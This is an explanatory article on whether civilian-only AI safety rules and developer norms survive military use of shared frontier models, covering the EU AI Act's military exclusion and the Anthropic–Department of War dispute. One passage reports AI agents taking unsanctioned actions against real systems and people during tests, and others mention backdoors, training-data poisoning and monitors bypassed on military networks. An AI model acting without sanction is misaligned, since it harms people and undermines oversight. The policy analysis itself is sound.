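# Whether civilian-only AI safety rules hold when militaries use the same models

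## Civilian-only AI rules and the models that militaries share

Civilian-only AI rules are laws, treaties, declarations and international bodies that govern artificial intelligence but exclude military or national security uses. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Such rules are based on the assumption that civilian and military products are different, so a legislature can regulate the one and leave the other to defence ministries. That approach works for tanks but less well for large AI models, because a handful of companies sell closely related versions of the same models to the public, businesses and armed forces. Military AI has no equivalent body of rules. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found several overlapping non-binding frameworks for it but no global agreement that regulates it. It is still unclear whether the safety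 practices that civilian rules require, or that developers have adopted voluntarily, continue when the customer is a military.

### Models, weights and products

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are the model families that have mattered most to the US military. Any fixed threshold is a convention because the frontier moves, but legislators have set some. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). European law uses a broader term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different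 products.

Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes until its outputs are good. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy and the necessary computer chips can run it.

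Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access. An army can use published weights without a contract, and the developer may never find out. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China generated military simulations with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

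The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples from a chosen field and by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. Engineers then add components such as a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with an interface and other software. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise becomes an "AI system" only with further components, such as a user interface.

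Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have good reason to get several products out of one model. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude to the public through an app, and to businesses through staff subscriptions or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model automatically. US security agencies use Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models that refuse less often when given classified material, better understand intelligence and defence documents, and are stronger in languages that matter to security agencies.

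A government version of a model can share its pre-training with the civilian product but differ in its post-training, surrounding software and contract, so "the same model" is a loose phrase. Users notice such differences. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

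Lawyers call something dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends without fundamental change. Frontier models fit this definition unusually well. For example, summarising reports is much the same task in an insurance office and a military headquarters.

### How the US military came to use them

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic began offering it to them that November through Palantir, a data analytics company, and Amazon Web Services (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Claude Gov reached the Department of Defense in March 2025. (The Trump administration renamed the department the Department of War by executive order that September, though a formal change needs an act of Congress.) In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. *Pentagon taps four commercial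 tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI also won awards.

In December 2025 the department followed with GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offered Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

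That number is a better measure of reach than of military importance. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified data, and the department presents its version of ChatGPT as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil offered no API and no way to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The claim about agents seems to conflict with the department's count of hundreds of thousands of them on the portal.

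The more sensitive work runs on classified networks. The War Department's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that have agreements with the department for these networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

Anthropic is missing from that list. The department wanted a contract term allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its usage policy's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal court in California held the government's measures unlawful in August, but that a federal appeals court left the company shut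 out of military contracts in September. By then the department had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers, and analysts on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence platform, were using ChatGPT and Grok. The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report relayed by the South Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Other armed forces can do the same. Few states can afford to train a frontier model, but many could license one. Mishra and colleagues note that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but have since dropped the bans.

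### What an AI safety norm is

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about what a developer does to keep a model from causing serious harm. It may rest on law, a company's published policy, or little more than common practice among developers.

Testing before release is one such norm. A developer checks whether a new model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and decides what protections it needs. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks that describe such tests and protections, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Legislatures have been slower. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Of all the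 provisions they collected, 22 percent were in binding law, so much of what armed forces might be exempt from is voluntary for everyone.

Developers also expect their models to refuse dangerous requests. Their safeguards include training the model to decline, and may also include software that watches for misuse and blocks it. Of the common norms, this is the one that military customers most obviously want to loosen. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the US military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a request can have an innocent explanation. A bomb disposal officer has better reasons to ask about explosives than an anonymous member of the public, and the trouble at the public health agency shows that refusals can get in the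 way of legitimate work even in a civilian office. A lower refusal rate therefore does not by itself prove that the norm has gone, because that also depends on which requests the model no longer refuses and who can send them.

A third norm is that developers report serious incidents to an authority or to the public so that others can learn from them. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues cite the institute's count of nineteen such events in ten test runs. Without the reports, nobody outside would have known of them. On a classified network, the people who see an incident may not be allowed to describe it to anyone who could fix the civilian version of the model.

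### Three ways to treat armed forces

Drafters of an AI law or treaty have to decide what to do about armed forces, and not deciding has consequences too.

AI safety laws can exclude military uses. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This military exclusion makes the Act, to that extent, a civilian-only instrument. Whether a system's use is exclusively military is easy to decide for missile guidance but much harder for a model that a defence ministry and a bank both rent from the same company.

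AI rules can omit any mention of military use. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI follow it voluntarily, according to Mishra and colleagues. The code has no clause that exempts or covers armed forces. A developer could in good faith apply it to a model for a defence ministry, or decide that the G7 meant it only for civilian products.

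Rules can also permit some purposes and forbid others. One of the clearest examples of such a purpose limit is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which states may use Antarctica "for peaceful purposes only". The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but it allows military personnel and equipment to support scientific research, so an air force may fly supplies to a research station. The limit depends on the use, whether or not the user is military. Its weakness is that governments can agree on the word "peaceful" and still disagree for decades about what it means.

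None of these choices determines what happens to a safety norm in practice. A developer may keep testing its military models even though no law requires it to, and a rule that formally covers armed forces may achieve nothing if inspectors cannot enter the facilities where the models are used.

### What it means for a norm to hold

A norm holds under military use if it meets four conditions. First, it still binds the developer, through law or the developer's own public commitment, when the customer is an armed force. Second, it still works in the model that soldiers and analysts use. Third, someone can still check whether it is being followed. Fourth, civilian users keep the protection they had, which they could lose if changes made for a military customer reach the products everyone else uses. A norm can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

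A norm of testing before release may still bind a developer even when outsiders cannot easily check that it was followed. Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. If that is right, the norm still binds the company, at least in the sense that it applies its own policy to the version it builds for security agencies. But Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments, so an outside researcher cannot simply rerun the tests, as anyone with a subscription can try to do with commercial Claude. Anthropic itself has no direct visibility into how the department uses the model, as the California court recorded, and it cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor assigns to prompts.

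## Four answers to whether the rules hold

Whether AI safety norms hold in military use is partly a question of fact and partly a dispute about who should set them. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US organisation critical of the AI industry, think leaving armed forces out of the rules weakens the rules for everyone. The legislators who passed the EU AI Act think armed forces need separate rules. The US Department of War thinks an elected government should decide how its forces use AI, and that the law limits that use enough. Anthropic thinks a developer should keep a few limits on its model whoever the customer is, because the developer knows where the model fails.

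A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by wanting separate military rules and also wanting developers to keep their own limits until governments write the rules. The views also concern different things, since the AI Now researchers and the EU's legislators disagree about how far a law should reach, while the department and Anthropic fell out over a contract.

### Leaving armed forces out weakens the norms

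The case for this view is that soldiers and civilians use related versions of the same models, and that engineers who write safety standards for one group borrow from the standards for the other. If an army accepts an AI system that nobody has shown to be safe enough, the supplier will find it easier to sell that system to a power company or a police force. Lowering the standard for armed forces therefore lowers it for everyone over time.

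Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make this argument in the terms of safety engineering, the discipline behind the standards for reactors, aircraft and weapons. Safety engineers call a system safe when they have reduced its risk of harm in a particular use to a level that society will tolerate. To answer who should choose that level, Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power.

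Starr helped found probabilistic risk analysis, in which engineers estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. To decide whether to go ahead, a society also needs a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will put up with, and a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper bound of 10<sup>-4</sup> deaths per person per year, about the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 10<sup>-8</sup>. In a population of 100 million, the upper bound comes to 10,000 deaths a year and the target to one.

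A threshold also depends on how people weigh different harms. Someone who cares most about what each individual suffers will think it worse for one person to lose a year to injury than for 365 people to lose a day each, although the total is the same. Starr observed that autocratic governments and military organisations tend to favour the welfare of the regime as a whole, while democracies weigh both the individual and the collective. Starr argued that in a democracy, engineers' job ends once they have measured the risk, and the public decides what to accept through its representatives and regulators.

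Khlaaf and West rely on Starr because he wanted the public to set the threshold even though he worked in the middle of a nuclear arms race. They think AI companies now cite a race with China as a reason to skip that step. No legislature or international body has fixed an acceptable rate of failures or deaths for AI systems, so developers both measure the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Starr's nuclear figures were also an engineer's suggestion, but what matters to Khlaaf and West is that regulators were free to reject them.

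Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism" because developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed what it means. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. The engineer starts from a target that someone else has set. At the strictest of the four levels that many industries use, a protective system may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the times it is needed. Khlaaf and West contrast this with AI safety frameworks in which developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but do not define the phrase or attach a number to the promise.

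They make a similar complaint about testing. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. AI developers, by contrast, test a model on general tasks and probe it for harmful answers (red-teaming). Good results may show that a model is capable, but they are weak evidence that it can pick out a military vehicle in bad light.

Khlaaf and West worry that defence departments will replace their long-standing safety standards with the AI industry's looser tests. The US military, for example, has a system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, a US defence group set up to determine how to evaluate generative AI. It tested capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and it ended with a new unit devoted to rapid experimentation.

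If they are right, civilian norms are a poor measure of whether a military model is safe. A developer could run the same pre-release tests on its military model, publish the results and let outsiders check them, and the system could still be unsafe for choosing targets.

*Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), argues that policymakers have worried so much about AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that they have neglected how armed forces already use it for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. The paper also identifies data as a link between civilian and military AI. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and information that helps advertisers find customers can also help an army locate people.

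Their examples vary in strength. Two are sales pitches, one from Microsoft suggesting that the Pentagon could use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to train battlefield systems, and one from the defence contractor Primer for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. Israel's Lavender system, which the authors link to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza, did use personal data to help select targets, but they acknowledge that it is not a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and West later cited more relevant reports that Israeli forces had used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic.

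Khlaaf and colleagues also think that civilian models endanger the armies that adopt them. An attacker can plant misleading material on websites that a developer later uses for training, and a military version built on that model will be compromised too. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from, and nobody can supply one for a model trained on much of the internet. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military models may need to be separate from commercial ones. Separation would not fix inaccuracy, as they concede, but it would make civilian-only laws easier to defend because soldiers and civilians would no longer share a product.

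On the law itself, the critics argue that national control is not enough. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, accepts that the AI Act leaves out military AI because EU member states have a sovereign right to protect their security. But she finds the case for purely national control "increasingly feeble", because military AI has effects across borders and the European Defence Fund shows that member states can already cooperate on defence when they want to. She proposes an EU framework for dual-use and military AI that borrows the AI Act's tiers of risk.

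The weakest step here is the claim that low military standards spread to civilian life. Khlaaf and West support it with a 2018 presentation called "NATO use of civil standards", a title that suggests borrowing in the other direction. They also say only that lower thresholds in defence "may" set a precedent for policing, energy and border control. The loose tests they criticise come from AI companies that also use them for civilian products. If the EU's Act had covered armed forces, the companies would presumably have offered the same tests to everyone.

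Supporters can reply that sharing a model can harm civilian standards without any formal precedent. A flaw from pre-training will be present in both the military's targeting tool and the hospital's chatbot. A developer that has persuaded an army to use its model can cite that when selling to less demanding customers. And if legislators exempt armed forces, they lose a chance to set a public threshold for the uses with the most lives at stake. These are sensible reasons to expect harm to civilian standards, but they are predictions, and neither AI Now paper documents a civilian regulator that lowered a standard because an army did so first.

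### Armed forces need separate rules

Defenders of military exclusions argue that a good safety rule depends on what a system is for. Civilian law aims to keep products from hurting people, while armed forces sometimes hurt people on purpose, under a different body of law and under governments responsible for national defence. Armed forces also have to keep secrets. Defenders therefore conclude that civilian rules would suit armed forces badly and should not apply to them.

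EU legislators gave their own reasons in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, a passage in the preamble that explains the law's rules without imposing any. They regarded public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The most relevant part is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionality. It would be no use for a product inspector to ask whether a guided missile might injure someone, because it is designed to do so. A military lawyer asks whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

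The recital also appeals to sovereignty, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A legislator who accepts this might think that intelligence agencies should test their AI far more thoroughly, but that the EU has no right to make them.

Legislators also mentioned the "operational needs" of national security work, without specifying them. Secrecy is an obvious candidate, since civilian safety norms depend on disclosure, and disclosure is risky in war. Suppose a model for analysing drone footage often misses vehicles at dusk. A public incident report would warn other users of the model, but the enemy could also use it to decide when to move. Secrecy is a better argument for confidential reports than for no reports, since an inspector with a security clearance could still read them.

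Another argument is that governments agreed to civilian AI rules only because those rules left their armed forces alone. The evidence for this is indirect. Although Csernatoni dislikes the exclusion, she writes that the differing security interests of major powers hamper an international consensus on military AI. This suggests that including armed forces would have made a civilian agreement harder to reach. But negotiations on those terms never took place, and the added difficulty might not have prevented an agreement. The argument is more convincing for the EU than for international agreements in general, because an EU clause on national security would have faced a treaty objection as well as a political one.

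Separate rules would first have to be written, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. One of the paper's authors works at the US Army War College, so the criticism comes partly from inside the military. The rule on proportionality covers what a commander should weigh before an attack, but not how an engineer can discover that a targeting model trained in forests will misidentify vehicles in a desert, which is one of the paper's examples.

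Simmons-Edler and colleagues also doubt that civilian and military applications of AI can stay separate. They describe the gap between the two as unusually small, so that an advance in one soon appears in the other. Governments that see civilian research as a military asset may then restrict publication or stop researchers from travelling, even if civilian rules exempt the armed forces.

A defender of separate rules can accept most of this and reply that governments should get on with writing them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want military rules rather than an extension of civilian law. They would give extra scrutiny to any system that meets two criteria. It must depend on machine learning in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings. It must also contribute to decisions about targeting or lethal force, even if it only advises the human who decides.

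This reply works better for weapons than for frontier models, which soldiers use largely for planning, logistics and paperwork. Many of those tasks would not meet the test about lethal force, and the law of armed conflict barely covers them. A defence ministry's AI office assistant could therefore be exempt from civilian rules because its user is military, yet fall outside military rules because its work involves no lethal force. If that assistant can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, it poses much the same risk as it would in a bank.

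### An elected government sets the limits

The Department of War argues that a private company lacks the authority to restrict national defence by forbidding, in a supply contract, something that the law allows. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that bind them. A supplier has no such mandate. The department therefore wants to use its AI for any lawful purpose.

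Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this department policy in January 2026 by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. When Anthropic refused, he accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to the order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

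In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge summarised the department's view as being that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. So the department claims the right to judge how reliable a model is in combat, as well as the right to choose its own operations. This view has some merit, because officers know the conditions in which they will use a tool and what the alternative is, and a model that makes mistakes may still make fewer than a tired analyst.

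The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, adds a practical worry about dependence. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says that a company that has become part of national security operations cannot leave the government uncertain about whether it may use the technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it may not enjoy the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a company's ability to withhold or put conditions on a critical technology is already an operational risk, even if the company intends no sabotage.

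A disputed offer shows how the veto might work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. Officials would not want to have to call a supplier during a missile attack. But allowing exceptions makes a limit more flexible, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

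Anthropic's lawyers answer that the government can buy another model if Anthropic's does not meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. In a brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of lawyers likewise wrote that a private company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and the department may turn them down. On this view, a usage limit is part of the product's description, like a truck manufacturer's refusal to certify its vehicle for deep water, and does not give the company control over military operations.

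AFPI's point about dependence is a fair response, because a customer cannot replace an embedded system immediately, and Hegseth gave the department six months to phase Claude out. But he also told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised the same concerns. The more easily the department can switch, the less a single supplier's refusal resembles a veto. The argument would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits.

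The claim that the law is a sufficient limit is harder to defend than the claim about authority. An "any lawful use" term gives only as much protection as the law does. If legislators have not considered a new capability, the term allows it, and if they later repeal a protection, the contract loosens too, without anyone renegotiating it. Domestic surveillance is the usual example. Khlaaf and colleagues noted in 2024 that a government could buy data from commercial brokers that it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain, and then train a model on it. Voters also cannot easily punish officials for a classified programme they don't know about.

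The department's defenders can say that this is a reason for Congress to change the law. A chief executive who fills a gap in the law answers to shareholders, and the next chief executive may fill it differently. The defenders can still accept some checks on the government. Thayer agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

The appeals court sided with the government because it considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision and that one judge dissented. The California court sided with Anthropic but agreed that the department is free to choose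 its AI vendor. The rulings concern what the secretary may do to a supplier, not whether existing law is an adequate safety rule for AI.

### The developer keeps a few limits

Anthropic accepts much of the Department of War's premise. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. He thinks that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, may one day be critical to national defence. But he argues that a developer knows things about its model that a customer does not, and that it should not knowingly supply the model for a use in which it expects dangerous failures. Where the law has also fallen behind what AI can do, a contract can temporarily set the missing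 limits.

Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but it wanted the two it kept, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, to apply wherever the department or its contractors used Claude. In an email to the department in January 2026, Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise.

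That reasoning suits the limit on weapons well. Amodei argues that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone. When a chatbot misreads an image, the user loses a few seconds and can correct it, but a weapon that makes the same mistake with nobody checking may kill a family. The limit is also temporary in principle, because the reason for it disappears if models become reliable enough and the military builds proper oversight. Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to that end.

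This reasoning fits the surveillance limit less well. Anthropic did give a technical reason for that limit, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Amodei worries mainly about what a model could do when it works properly. The US government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and analysts have never had time to combine them for a whole population. A capable model could automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. This argument is about liberty and outdated law, on which an AI developer has no more expertise than anyone else.

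Critics of the industry and supporters of the department can therefore object to Anthropic's position on similar grounds. Starr would have engineers measure a risk and the public decide whether to accept it. Amodei does both when he judges that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and his statement gives no acceptable error rate. Khlaaf and West would want elected representatives, courts and civil society to set that rate. AFPI would leave it to officials who answer to the president and the people.

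In Anthropic's defence, declining to sell a product for one purpose is a smaller step than deciding what risks a country may take. The public can still set a stricter threshold, and the government can buy from someone else, which Amodei explicitly accepts. Khlaaf and West object mainly to developers who relax their standards to sell to armed forces, whereas Anthropic lost a customer because it refused to do so. It would still help if Anthropic published a measurable standard for lifting its limit on weapons, so that others could argue about where that standard is set.

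The department worried instead about what else a developer might put into a model. Michael warned in a memo that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also suggested that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The worry about hidden behaviour applies to every AI supplier, since nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do.

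The claim about remote control failed in court. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and its case came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic.

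The same evidence weakens Anthropic's position in another way. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. Such a limit works only while the customer honours the contract, and Anthropic cannot see whether it does. A government's promise still has some value, because officials who break it risk a scandal or a lawsuit, but it offers much less protection than the word "safeguard" suggests.

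Nothing compels a developer to keep its limits, either. OpenAI dropped its own ban on military use in January 2024, as Csernatoni recounts. If one developer holds out, a customer can turn to a competitor that does not, as the department did. OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the department, although employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### Where the answers part

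Some of this disagreement is about values, and evidence can't settle whether a minister or an engineer should make the final decision about a weapon. But each side also relies on claims that could turn out to be false.

One answer depends on how much the exclusions cover. If they cover little more than missile guidance and other purely military systems, critics of the AI Act have less to fear from them, and a developer must still follow the civilian rules for a model it sells to everyone. Recital 24 supports this narrow reading for AI systems with both military and civilian purposes. A broad exclusion, under which a defence contract frees a developer from duties it would otherwise have, would be much harder to justify by the special nature of war.

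Anthropic's view depends on whether safeguards still work once a model moves to military networks. A refusal trained into the weights may persist, but a monitor that runs only on the company's servers will not. The answer also matters to the department, which cannot plausibly complain of a veto if the supplier has no way to exercise one.

The case for separate rules depends on exemptions staying narrow. Its defenders assume that officials will apply words such as "exclusively" and "military" in good faith, even when a wider reading would be convenient. Governments have argued over similar purpose limits in Antarctic, space and nuclear agreements since the 1950s, so this assumption can be checked against that record. If those exemptions grew to cover whatever armed forces wanted, the EU's legislators trusted officials too much.

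Khlaaf and West have the most to prove on whether civilians are affected. They need cases where a lower military standard made civilian life more dangerous, not just cases where armed forces and civilians used the same technology. If cases of such harm are rare, a military exclusion may be bad for soldiers and people in war zones but harmless to civilians elsewhere, such as patients in a Lyon hospital.

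Finally, the EU's legislators and the Department of War both assume that military rules are good enough where civilian rules stop applying. That can be true only if military rules cover the model itself as well as the decision to fire. An army can have strict rules on when to attack a building but none on who tests the model that suggested the attack.

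## What the military exclusions in AI law cover

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but its text does not exclude the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies therefore appears to keep its legal duties for that model. A government could reasonably argue that those duties should not apply to a model built only for its army.

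The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on models and has published guidance on several parts of the Act. The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act provides that the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" they are supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" supplying or using them. Systems that are not supplied in the EU are also excluded if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. An example would be an American system that runs on servers in Virginia and sends target reports to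 military officers in Germany.

The Act's first major amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change this wording. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* marks no change to the paragraph. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion depend on a system's purpose rather than on the product. An image-analysis program can be exempt from the Act while an army uses it to find artillery, and then be covered once the army lends it to the police.

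The phrase "with or without modification" means that the Act does not apply to an army's use of a commercial chatbot, whether the army uses it as sold or retrains it first. Without the phrase, a regulator could argue that an unaltered civilian product is still civilian when a soldier uses it.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers contractors as well as ministries. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a private company that an intelligence agency hires to recognise people's faces in real time. That work is outside the Act, even though the Act tightly restricts police use of the same technique. But because the user's identity does not matter, being a military body is not enough to qualify for the exclusion. A defence ministry that uses AI to rank applicants for civilian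 office jobs would struggle to call that a defence purpose, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act does not define a defence purpose, so such cases remain open.

The exclusion is narrow mainly because of the word "exclusively". If a company offers the same face-recognition system for policing and for national security, the European Commission treats it as dual-use and expects the company to comply with the Act. Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, omits the word from its opening sentence. A supplier would have a weak argument if it relied on that omission, because the recital later brings systems with mixed purposes into scope, and a recital cannot override an article.

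The Act also does not define "national security". The Court of Justice has described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. It does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts. The Act does cover ordinary police work and the protection of "public security".

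The distinction between national security and public security is hard to apply. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in almost the same terms. The Court separates them by how grave and specific the threat is, so a particular terrorist plot may concern national security while the standing risk of serious crime concerns public security. Vogiatzoglou objects that a supplier cannot apply this test before it sells a product, because the answer depends on what happens later. The word "exclusively" helps somewhat, because a supplier that cannot rule out police use has to assume that the Act applies.

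### Systems with mixed or changing purposes

Recital 24 explains how the exclusion applies to AI systems with both civilian and military uses. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. If a provider sells a system to both an army and a police force, the provider must make it comply with the Act. The army may still use the system without a deployer's duties.

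The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reach the same result for systems intended for both police and intelligence agencies. Such a system can be high-risk, in which case the provider must manage its risks, document its data, make human oversight possible and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. An intelligence agency that buys the system has no duties under the Act but still gets a product that meets civilian requirements.

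Whether armies will usually benefit in this way depends on what suppliers find profitable. Vogiatzoglou reasoned in 2024 that a supplier can either meet the civilian rules or maintain a second version that ignores them, and doubted that a version for national security alone would be profitable. European governments are now sharply increasing defence spending, which makes a military-only product a better business than it was then.

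A military system comes under the Act as soon as someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, and that user must make sure it complies. This rule closes a loophole, but some critics think it applies too late. In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or trained the system. Military training data may be secret, for instance, or include data about people who never consented.

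Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to pass procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. This is a good answer to the claim that military AI has no rules at all, but a weaker one to Ajanovic, because certifying that a camera system can find vehicles in fog doesn't show that it works equally well for travellers of different ages and skin colours.

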